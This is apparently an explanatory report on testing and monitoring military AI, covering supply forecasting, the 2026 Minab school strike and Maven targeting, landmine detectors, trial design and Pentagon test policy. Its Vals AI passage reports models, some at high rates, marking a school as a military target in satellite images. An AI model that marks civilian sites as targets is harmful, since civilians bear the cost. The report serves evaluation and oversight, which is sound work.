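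Testers can measure how much a model's forecasts worsen as reports go missing by withholding 10%, 30% and 70% of the reports in old records and comparing the forecasts with actual use each time. They should withhold reports at random in some tests and from the busiest units in others, because only gaps in the busiest units' reports cause the bias in the example.

A unit can forecast its needs from its own records without depending on the network. It knows its recent use better than headquarters does, but it can't see what the depot has in stock or what other units need. Local computing also takes up space. The F-35 squadron server travels in several cases of about 200 pounds each and typically needs a whole room on a ship. Squadrons that leave it behind need an internet connection to send data home for processing, and GAO found that connections at forward locations can be slow or non-existent.

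Manual procedures need the least equipment but the most labour. Staff at one F-35 location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information that ALIS should have recorded automatically, roughly the work of three to five full-time employees. Users also warned that people can overlook something critical in a spreadsheet. A simpler procedure is to agree on a default in advance, such as sending 400 items a day to any unit that has been silent for two days. This keeps a fighting unit supplied, but wastes 300 items a day if the unit isn't fighting and its radio is broken.

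Forces can switch off the network in peacetime to find out how long such procedures last. In 2018, GAO recommended operating the F-35 without ALIS for extended periods in a variety of scenarios. The Pentagon agreed, but by December 2019 it had not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly without a connection.

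## Outdated target records: the Minab school strike

A target record that reaches planners intact can still be wrong if the site has changed since an analyst described it. This seems to have happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran.

### The strike and who carried it out

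The school was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* dates the school's separation from the compound to 2016. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances between the school and the base, apparently complete by 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and a Google Maps entry, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

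Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International reported 156, including 120 children, using Iranian data that nobody could verify independently, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180. The research group Airwars used open sources to list the victims by name and age, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

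The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, but there is strong evidence that its forces carried out the strike. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that, within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought this likely. They add that US forces were attacking targets in southern Iran at the time, while Israel struck missile launch sites in the west. In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that two American Tomahawk missiles had hit the school and its grounds, and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. These officials are anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to blame their own side falsely.

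The Pentagon has published no findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside the command that ran the war. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In November, a Pentagon official still declined to comment because of an ongoing investigation, as NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports.

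A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the US had not met its duty to check, as far as possible, whether the school was a military target. It also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The compound was probably a deliberate target, the US military's term for one it selects in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Military lawyers examine Central Command's list of such targets, which the US has built up over decades. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software check for changes between satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not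 know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

A preliminary inquiry, which the New York Times reported in March, attributed the strike to outdated maps and intelligence. Bloomberg's report in September was broader. It blamed "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI", as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* quotes it. The Los Angeles Times gives what appears to be the same account in full:

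1. Analysts had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry.
2. By 2019, one analyst had noticed changes at the site and written remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database used for targeting.
3. In February 2026, staff loaded the site into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, along with other possible targets. The Guard's navy was a priority, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.
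4. The government wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
5. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had not involved the group in planning.

Maven made the fast pace possible. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The pace remained high after the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

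Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

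### A stale record, a misread image or a missing check

The public evidence best supports the explanation that nobody updated the target record. The satellite images are publicly available, the preliminary inquiry and the later investigation are both consistent with this explanation, and the analyst's remarks suggest that part of the US intelligence system had the information needed to question the entry.

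There is also good evidence that people failed to check, although it comes mostly from anonymous officials. They describe a missing civilian-harm review and staff who assumed Maven would catch stale data. The "overreliance on AI" in Bloomberg's report is part of this human failure, because the accounts describe people trusting the software to make a check that its maker says was not part of its function. It is unclear whether the civilian-harm team would have caught the error. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

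No public account reports that a model misread an image of the school. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) states that US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and Albergotti reports that Anthropic's Claude summarised documents within Maven. Neither account connects a model's output to this site. Albergotti adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this one was fixed and already on the list. The unpublished investigation could still change this account.

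### Why an accurate model would not have caught the error

Suppose a program ranks possible targets by how much their loss would weaken Iran's navy, using each site's coordinates, category and description. If the school's category is "Revolutionary Guard naval facility", a high rank is correct for that input. A better ranking program would rank the school just as high, because the error is in the input and the program isn't designed to check it.

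For software that works only from the record, this is a concept shift. The entry for the site was the same in 2026 as before the separation, but the correct answer had changed from a military building to a school. As with the missing supply reports, a test would not reveal the problem if testers took the correct answers from the same database, because they would count it as correct when a program recommended the school as a target.

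Image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to check how people were using the building. A recogniser that detects vehicles and launchers could correctly find none in the school yard, but this would not contradict the target record, because a barracks or headquarters can also have an empty yard.

### The Vals test

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in more information than human analysts, including the satellite images and the internet listings. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It describes three experiments on whether general-purpose AI models would help to pick targets. Two used drone scenes modelled on the war in Ukraine, and the third used real satellite images of Minab.

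The researchers tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). For Minab, they used images from 2024 and 2025, by which time the wall had stood for years. One image shows children on a playground, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The researchers asked each model 32 times to mark military targets with points or boxes, sometimes with a limit of three. They counted the school as marked if a point fell inside its outline or a box covered the building.

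Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 trials (69%), while the three OpenAI models never marked it. Opus 5.5's rate was double that of any other company's model, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

These rates depend on both how readily a model marks targets and how well it distinguishes a school from a base. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in only 6% of its satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. A model that marks nothing will never mark the school, even if it misreads the image. The zero for OpenAI's models is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the school. When the task was worded differently, the same three models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials.

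With 32 trials, the sampling error is also large, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. More trials would narrow that range but still cover a single site, so the test can't show how often these models mistake schools for military buildings in general. The counting rule may also have made some errors look worse than they were, because a single large box around the whole area would count as marking the school.

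The test shows that recent imagery is not enough if the model that reads it is unreliable, but it does not show that any of these models had a part in the strike. The models were also given recent images and no target record, while the planners in February had a record that wrongly classified the site. Vals AI states that it did not specifically assess how accurately the models pick targets, whether their answers would be lawful in a war, or how well they would do in the US military's procedures. It also had no access to the versions that some developers make for the government.

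Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, that it bans users for such behaviour, and that it was already developing more safeguards. It called the results unacceptable but said the test measured image recognition, not Claude's competence in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and is working on safeguards for drones and drone software. Google said its models are not designed for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg.

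### Checks for outdated records

Expiry dates would make old target records visible. Each record would show when someone last confirmed the site's use, and after a set period the targeting software would stop listing the site until someone confirmed it again. Suppose 2% of the sites on a list of 1,000 stop being military each year. After ten years, about 180 records will be wrong if nobody rechecks them. Rechecking every site once a year, spread evenly over the year, would keep the number at about ten, provided the rechecks catch every change.

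In Minab, a yearly expiry date would have required about eight reviews between the end of the building work and the strike. But a busy analyst can renew a record with one click, so renewal should require new evidence, such as a recent image and a note on what it shows. The rule would also have to cover remarks in other systems. A search by coordinates could have found the 2019 remarks if the two databases had been connected.

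Fresh imagery before a strike can reveal changes since the last review, and it works best when reviewers compare it with older images. Without that comparison, a walled building next to a base may look normal to someone who has been told it belongs to the base. Automatic comparison is quick but produces false alarms, since some new walls are built at most bases over ten years. A person still has to interpret the changes, because a new street entrance and a football pitch suggest a different use of the site than a new fence does.

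In an independent search for civilian use, reviewers take the coordinates without the military label and look for a school, clinic or business there, using maps, websites and local listings. This would probably have worked in Minab. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The search can miss places that don't appear in public sources, and an opponent could invent a clinic to protect a base. A match should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone removes or approves the target.

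At half an hour per site, the search would take 500 hours for 1,000 targets, or about six working days for a team of ten. That is too slow for the last days before a war, but planners who have kept a target list for decades could do most of the work in peacetime and a shorter check before the strike.

If each of these three checks missed one stale record in five, and the misses were independent, fewer than one in 100 would get past all of them. But the misses will not be independent if every reviewer starts from the same label. That dependence is also a reason for caution about the feature Palantir added to Maven after the strike. According to a person familiar with the matter, the feature re-reviews the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and has already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught or missed, and it can find a contradiction only if the evidence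 is in the data it searches.

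## Testing before deployment

Testers could measure how well Palantir's new feature works by planting outdated records in a copy of the target database and counting how many the feature flags. Target-recognition and supply-forecasting models need similar tests, in which testers create the conditions that might cause a failure. A random sample of the old data is a poor substitute because it contains those conditions only about as often as the full data does.

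### Testing by operating condition

Testers start by listing the operating conditions, meaning the target, sensor and environment settings in which the model has to work. For example, a drone's recogniser might have to work on five kinds of terrain, at three viewing angles, with two types of camera, and on vehicles either in the open or under nets, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. To test the model on a setting it was not trained on, testers keep all data with that setting out of training and use it for the test.

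| What testers hold out | Example | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A scene | Train on sand and bare soil, test in woodland | Accuracy on familiar vehicles in new terrain |
| A sensor | Train on one camera, test on another | Accuracy after a change of equipment |
| A period | Train on footage up to August, test on December | The effect of snow, and of any camouflage adopted since August |
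| A target type | Leave one launcher out of training | How often the software flags an unknown vehicle instead of naming a known one |
| A deployment | Leave out one unit's records from overseas | Forecast error for a unit in unfamiliar operations |

Changing one setting at a time shows which one lowers accuracy. The public results of the US Air Force's missile test could not show this, because the test changed several settings together. Testers also need to try several changes at once, because a combination can be much harder to handle than each change alone. A recogniser may identify a tank under a net on sand and an uncovered tank in snow, but miss a tank under a snow-covered net.

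Each combination needs its own score. A model that fails 1% of the time in 59 combinations and 50% of the time in the sixtieth has an average failure rate of only 1.8%, but an opponent who discovers the sixtieth will use it as often as possible.

For a supply forecaster, testers should also replay old reports in the order they arrived. Suppose a unit's use jumps from 100 to 400 items a day, and a simple model forecasts each day's use as the average of the last five reports. If every report arrives overnight, the forecasts fall short by a total of 900 items before they catch up. If each report takes three days longer, the total shortfall is 1,800. A test that sorts the reports by date of use would show a shortfall of 900 even if the reports had arrived late. Testers can also add longer delays to find out how much delay the model can tolerate.

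### The landmine study and near-duplicate images

Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin tested a detector both ways in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (2026). The PFM-1 is a small plastic mine designed to be scattered over wide areas. According to Red Sky Alliance's *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, the researchers took more than 5,800 photographs of an inert mine on different kinds of ground around a university campus. They then collected a separate set of data in new places with new cameras, using the inert mine and 3D-printed copies.

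*AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports percentage results for two versions of the detector, one trained only on the mine images and the other also trained on photographs of everyday objects.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | Original collection | 57 | 93 |
| Mines only | Separate collection | 74 | 24 |
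| Mines and everyday objects | Original collection | 94 | 85 |
| Mines and everyday objects | Separate collection | 80 | 14 |

The first version found 93 of every 100 mines in the original test images and raised about 70 false alarms per 100 mines. In the separate collection, it found 24 of every 100 and raised about eight false alarms. Its precision was therefore higher in the separate collection, at about 75% compared with 57%, so a buyer who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

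The inert mine has a Cyrillic letter cut into it, which the network could have used as a shortcut. This probably doesn't explain the fall, because the detector recognised the printed copies at least as well as the inert mine. New ground and new cameras made the second test harder. The first test may also have been too easy, since thousands of photographs of one mine are bound to include many that look alike. The published figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

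The low recall matters less for the method's intended use. Binghamton University (2026), where the researchers work, describes the method as a first pass to decide whether an area is suspicious. If 20 mines are in view and the detector has a 14% chance of finding each one, it will find at least one 95% of the time. But this assumes the misses are independent. If tall grass hides all 20, the detector may miss the whole minefield.

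*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) measured the effect of duplicates more directly, using photographs of shop products. After a random split, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. The network was right on 43.8% of those images and 28.7% of the rest. Its accuracy on the full test set would therefore be about 38%, nine points higher than on the images without a copy. Memorisation probably explains most of that difference, although the duplicated products might also be easier to recognise.

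Deleting exact copies is not enough, because networks also memorise near-identical images, as *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of computer hardware, uses a stricter procedure:

1. Software gives each image a 64-bit fingerprint, so that similar images get similar fingerprints.
2. It groups images whose fingerprints differ from that of a central image in at most six bits.
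3. It assigns each whole group to either training or testing.

The leakage rate is then

test images with a group member in training / all test images

This rate is 0 for the grouped split and 0.75 for a random one. But grouping does not remove shared surroundings. Two photographs of a field taken from opposite sides may have very different fingerprints but show the same grass, so testers still need to hold out whole sites.

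Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) did this with a second landmine dataset in *SULAND_v2*. They trained 35 detectors on images from Italy and tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and ranges from 0 to 1. All 35 scored lower on the American images. The best detector on the Italian images, a YOLO model, scored 0.908, but most YOLO models scored below about 0.53 on the American images. RF-DETR-Large scored highest on the American images, falling only from 0.880 to 0.799.

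A buyer could reasonably prefer RF-DETR-Large on this evidence, but 0.799 is probably a little too high as a forecast for a third country. Once the buyer has used the American images to choose among 35 detectors, those images are no longer an independent test of the winner, so the buyer would need to check it at another site.

Errors in the test labels can also make a model appear to fail. In the original version of this dataset, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same predictions, the average for five detectors trained on the original labels rose from 10.1% to 35.0%. The swapped labels had therefore caused most of the apparent collapse in performance on the American images, though a large gap remained.

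### How many trials a test needs

Suppose testers want to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. If its true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure would be

0.99ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A run of 299 trials without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Repeating this for all 60 combinations takes 17,940 trials.

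Good models can also fail this test. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the same confidence.

The trials must be independent, and 299 frames from a few drone passes are not. If each pass supplies *m* frames whose results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* frames are worth roughly

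*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent trials. With 30 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, 299 frames are worth about 19 trials. Near-duplicates thus make a test look larger than it is, even if none of them are in the training set.

A looser requirement takes far fewer trials to check. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure for each combination, or 1,740 in total. That limit may be enough for software that suggests images to an analyst, but not for a weapon that picks its own targets.

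### Reducing the number of trials

In a designed experiment, testers spread the trials so that each one provides information about several settings. In the simplest version, they assume that each setting changes the odds of failure by a fixed factor, whatever the other settings are. They then estimate nine numbers instead of 60: one for the baseline, four for terrain, two for angle, and one each for camera and nets. Every trial in snow helps estimate the effect of snow, whichever camera took the picture.

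This assumption fails for the snow-covered net, where two settings are harmless separately but not together. Testers can guard against such cases by choosing combinations that include every pair of settings at least once. For this recogniser, 15 of the 60 combinations are enough. At 299 trials each, they take 4,485 trials, a quarter of the number needed for all 60. The other 45 combinations go untested, on the assumption that no failure requires three or more particular settings at once.

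Sequential testing reduces the number of trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the model. Suppose testers want at least a 95% chance of accepting a model that fails 0.1% of the time and at least the same chance of rejecting one that fails 1% of the time. A fixed test needs 628 trials and permits two failures. A standard sequential test can accept a model after 326 trials without a failure, and takes about 400 trials on average when the model fails 0.1% of the time. It rejects a very bad model within a few dozen trials.

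Testers must set the stopping rule in advance, since stopping whenever the results look good would let too many bad models pass. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. If testers start in summer and stop early because the results are excellent, they will have no data on snow. Testing the conditions in random order avoids this, but it may be impractical if each change of condition requires another flight or another season.

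### Simulated and synthetic data

Simulation can supply conditions that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to stage. One simple method is to alter real images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called DeepTest that changes brightness, contrast, scale and rotation to look for failures. This can imitate a badly exposed photograph, but it can't show anything the camera didn't capture, such as what is behind a tree. A full simulator builds the vehicle and its surroundings in three dimensions and calculates what the sensor would record. It can cover any angle or weather its developers have modelled, but it can't test a kind of camouflage they didn't think of.

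To measure the gap between simulated and real results, testers can recreate some live trials in the simulator and run the model on both versions. They can then correct the simulated failure rate:

real failure rate ≈ failure rate in all simulated trials + (real failures − simulated failures) / number of paired trials

Suppose a model fails in 6% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it fails 12 times on the real images and 7 times on the simulated ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Adding that difference to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

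Simulation helps more when the model fails in the same cases in simulation as in live trials. If six of the seven simulated failures match real ones, the estimate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The 100 live trials alone would leave an uncertainty of about six points, so the 10,000 simulated trials add very little. If the simulator had reproduced 11 of the 12 real failures and added one false one, the uncertainty would be about three points.

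The correction also assumes that the gap is the same in conditions where no live trials were run. This is hard to justify for a new enemy launcher, which testers can simulate but not photograph. The gap can be very large, as it was for the networks that Rainey and colleagues trained on simulated radar images without added noise.

Synthetic images have done better as training data when developers have some pictures of the place where they will use the model. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) trained a landmine detector on computer-generated scenes, adapted with ten unlabelled photographs from the American site in SULAND. The detector scored 0.481 on the American images. YOLOv8 detectors that Lekhak and colleagues trained on thousands of real Italian images scored between 0.307 and 0.486 there. The comparison is rough because the synthetic study seems to have used the older labels,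 but a simulator and a few photographs of the intended site may be able to replace a lot of real data from another site.

The ten photographs came from the test images. Removing the matching frames from the test left the score almost unchanged at 0.482, so the detector had not simply memorised them. But other frames from the same video sequences stayed in the test, so the result applies only to a site that developers have already photographed.

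### What the rules require

US law requires realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production. For autonomous weapons, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testing a model on images randomly held out from an old dataset would not meet that standard. Because the directive covers weapons, it does not apply to supply forecasting models, and it probably does not apply to software that only labels images for an analyst.

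Under the Pentagon's broader AI principles, from 2020, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. NATO adopted almost the same wording in 2021. Neither text sets a number of trials or explains how narrowly to define a use. A recogniser whose stated use is "finding tanks" might pass on desert images alone, whereas one approved for "finding tanks in the desert" would need new tests before a winter deployment. NATO's principles leave much of the work to national certification procedures, so two member states could test the same software quite differently.

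In 2023, the National Academies found that the US Air Force's existing test procedures could not be applied directly to AI, and urged the service to develop AI-specific ones as soon as possible. The Air Force had little practice in testing AI. Apart from possible secret programmes, it had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major acquisitions. Of the 80 Air Force AI projects that GAO counted in April 2021, 74 were still in research and development.

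The National Academies do not set a general number of trials, because the right amount depends on urgency, risk and the users' needs. They distinguish among a single algorithm (such as a target detector), a system built around several algorithms (such as Maven), and a joint system in which a person and software depend on each other. Testers can check a detector on its own with stored images, but for a joint system they also have to test the people, for example by measuring how often hurried analysts accept a wrong label.

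Pentagon procedures make some of these checks difficult. Seif and colleagues, who include a member of the Pentagon's test office, explain that contractors, development testers and operational testers work in separate organisations with different aims. The contractor may keep its training data private, and the government may be unable to share sensitive test data. Neither side can then calculate the leakage rate alone. A possible solution is for both to give image fingerprints to a trusted third party.

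### A smaller test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the independent authority on whether new US weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

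Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 GAO report on the effects. Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, a larger cut than the first figures suggest because some posts had been vacant. The office was back to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled and no longer needed oversight. But the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track procurement scheme.

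Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their background, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That expertise matters for testing target-recognition and logistics-forecasting models that have to work under jamming. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops, but it did not report a confirmed case.

Outsiders will also find it harder to follow the results. In August 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* reported that the office had taken its annual reports off its public website, although the law requires it to publish them. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for detailed results, since a list of failure rates by condition would show an opponent where to hide,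 but it is a weaker reason to remove whole reports, some of which had been public for years. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure the Pentagon fixes serious defects.

### The acceleration strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires. Directive 3000.09 and the AI principles are policy rather than law, so the board might in principle be able to waive them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release.

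In November 2025, Hegseth gave the reason for moving faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, troops are in more danger if they wait years for a good tool than if they get an imperfect one early. A War on the Rocks article that criticizes the strategy still calls the removal of these barriers long overdue. A single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, while AI developers may update their models every few weeks.

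Distribution shift strengthens the case for approving models quickly. After a recogniser has spent 18 months in approval, the enemy may no longer use the camouflage it was tested on. The Ukrainian team that retrains its drone-sound model within about a week would gain little from a year-long test. Early use can also reveal conditions that the tests did not cover.

The main criticism is that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. War on the Rocks reports that the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026, with no matching increase in test staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and ordered standard testing methods, but did not make any office responsible for assurance or fund it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began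 developing better test procedures in the spring and then lost staff. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

According to the article, the department relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors, and the 2024 accuracy figures for Maven and human analysts come from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. Without newer results, outsiders cannot tell whether recognition has improved as adoption has sped up.

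Whether 30 days is long enough to test a model depends on what the government has prepared before the model arrives. Completing the 17,940 trials in the earlier example in that time would require 598 a day. A computer can test a model on that many stored images in minutes, but no air force could stage 598 live trials a day for a month. A fast and useful test therefore needs labelled images from every important condition, which the government has collected beforehand and kept from vendors. It would also need some live trials of the whole system, including its users, and those are hard to fit into a month. The 30-day goal would be easier to justify if new models started with low-risk tasks after the stored-image tests and were used for targeting only after the live trials.

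## Monitoring and updating a deployed model

A test before release estimates a model's error in the conditions that testers staged or recorded. To know whether the error is still acceptable in the field after release, a force has to learn what the targets were or what units needed, and it often learns this late or never. A vehicle may drive off before anyone identifies it. A strike video may show an explosion but not whether the tank was inflatable. A six-month demand forecast takes six months to check, and if the unit runs out of parts in the meantime, its records show what it used rather than what it needed.

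Confirmed cases are not a random sample. Suppose a recogniser names 1,000 vehicles. It is right on 95% of the 600 in clear view and 50% of the 400 that are partly hidden, or 77% overall. Analysts later confirm the identity of one in ten of the clear vehicles and one in 100 of the partly hidden ones. The recogniser was right on about 59 of these 64 confirmed cases, or 92%, so it looks much better than it is. Counting each clear case ten times and each partly hidden case 100 times would bring the estimate back to 77%, but the figure for partly hidden vehicles would rest on only four cases. If analysts never confirm any partly hidden vehicles, no weighting can correct the estimate.

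Developers therefore combine several checks, most of which can be run without knowing the right answers. The table shows how each check would respond to an example of each kind of shift.

| Change in the field | Arrival and format checks | Comparison of inputs | Accuracy estimate without labels | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the first snow falls | Miss it | Finds it | May find it | Finds it |
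| Prior shift: real targets fall from half of all objects to 2% | Miss it | Usually finds it | Too optimistic unless corrected | Finds it |
| Concept shift: friendly troops start to drive captured enemy tanks | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if analysts can learn who is driving |
| Unknown class: a new launcher makes up 1% of objects | Miss it | Rarely finds it | Rarely finds it | Finds it if the sample is large enough |

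### Checks on the incoming data

The easiest automated checks test whether every unit's report arrived on time, whether an image has the expected size and sensor settings, and whether each number is physically possible. These checks find broken links and some errors in units of measurement. If a sensor switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a rule that air temperatures must lie between −40 and 60 will reject a reading of 68 (20°C) but accept a reading of 50 (10°C). The checks also accept a false report if its numbers are plausible.

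Drift tests compare recent inputs with the training data. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks at one measurement at a time, such as the brightness of an image. For each brightness *v*, let F(*v*) be the share of training images darker than *v* and G(*v*) the same share for recent images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over *v* of |F(*v*) − G(*v*)|

With *n* training images and *m* recent ones, it raises an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate if

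D > 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

For 10,000 training images and 200 recent ones, the limit for D is about 0.10. Suppose 90% of the training images are darker than a certain level, but only 40% of the 200 recent ones, taken after a snowfall, are. D is then at least 0.50, which is above the limit, so the test raises an alarm.

With 20,000 recent images, the limit falls to 0.017, so a difference of two percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm even if it has no effect on the model. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive frames from one flight are not. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a team that runs the test on 500 measurements should expect about 25 false alarms each time. Dividing the 5% among all 500 tests solves this, but raises the limit for 200 recent images from 0.10 to 0.16.

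Such a test can easily miss a new launcher. If the launcher appears in 1% of the images and nothing else changes, F and G cannot differ by more than 0.01 in the underlying data, however strange the launcher looks. Scoring each image for familiarity is more likely to find it. Testing one measurement at a time can also miss changes in how measurements combine, for example if bright images used to show deserts and now show snow.

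Drift can also be harmless. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on noisy simulated images, then tested them on simulated images without the noise. Their detector flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free images as unfamiliar, but the four networks they examined closely classified 91% to 99% of them correctly. Across all 50 networks, the share of real 30-degree images that the detector accepted as familiar had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). For real images at the usual angles, the correlation was 0.36, which is still too weak for the detector to replace measuring accuracy.

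A loss of accuracy without input drift is more dangerous than the reverse because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. Captured tanks look the same as they did before capture, and the target record for the school in Minab did not change, so comparing new inputs with old ones could not reveal either error.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled field data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. Another uses labelled test images to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of the test images, developers choose the threshold that 90% of them exceed. If only 70% of the field images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy in the field is 70%.

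Both methods rely on confidence falling when accuracy does. In the Air Force's missile test, the program's confidence stayed high, so averaging it would not have revealed the failure. Confidently misclassifying a launcher as a lorry raises the estimated accuracy.

For a covariate shift that the old data cover, developers can instead reweight the old test results, as in the earlier desert example. Running two different models on the same images gives a more certain result. If they label 20% of the vehicles differently, at least one model is wrong on each of those vehicles, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The actual rate could be higher, because models trained on the same library may make the same mistake, such as calling the launcher a lorry.

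### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, a computer draws a sample of the model's outputs, and people determine the correct answer for each one. Every output has a known chance of selection, which removes the bias towards vehicles in clear view. An audit also measures accuracy directly, so it can detect any kind of shift.

The sample has to include images in which the model found nothing. In the earlier example, 100 tanks are spread over 1,000 images. If the model finds 60 of them in good weather and 30 in snow, a random 50 of the unflagged images will contain about two missed tanks in good weather and three or four in snow. One such sample is too small to distinguish the two conditions, so auditors need several days' worth. Rare objects also require large samples. If a launcher makes up 1% of objects, an audit of 100 objects has a 63% chance of including at least one.

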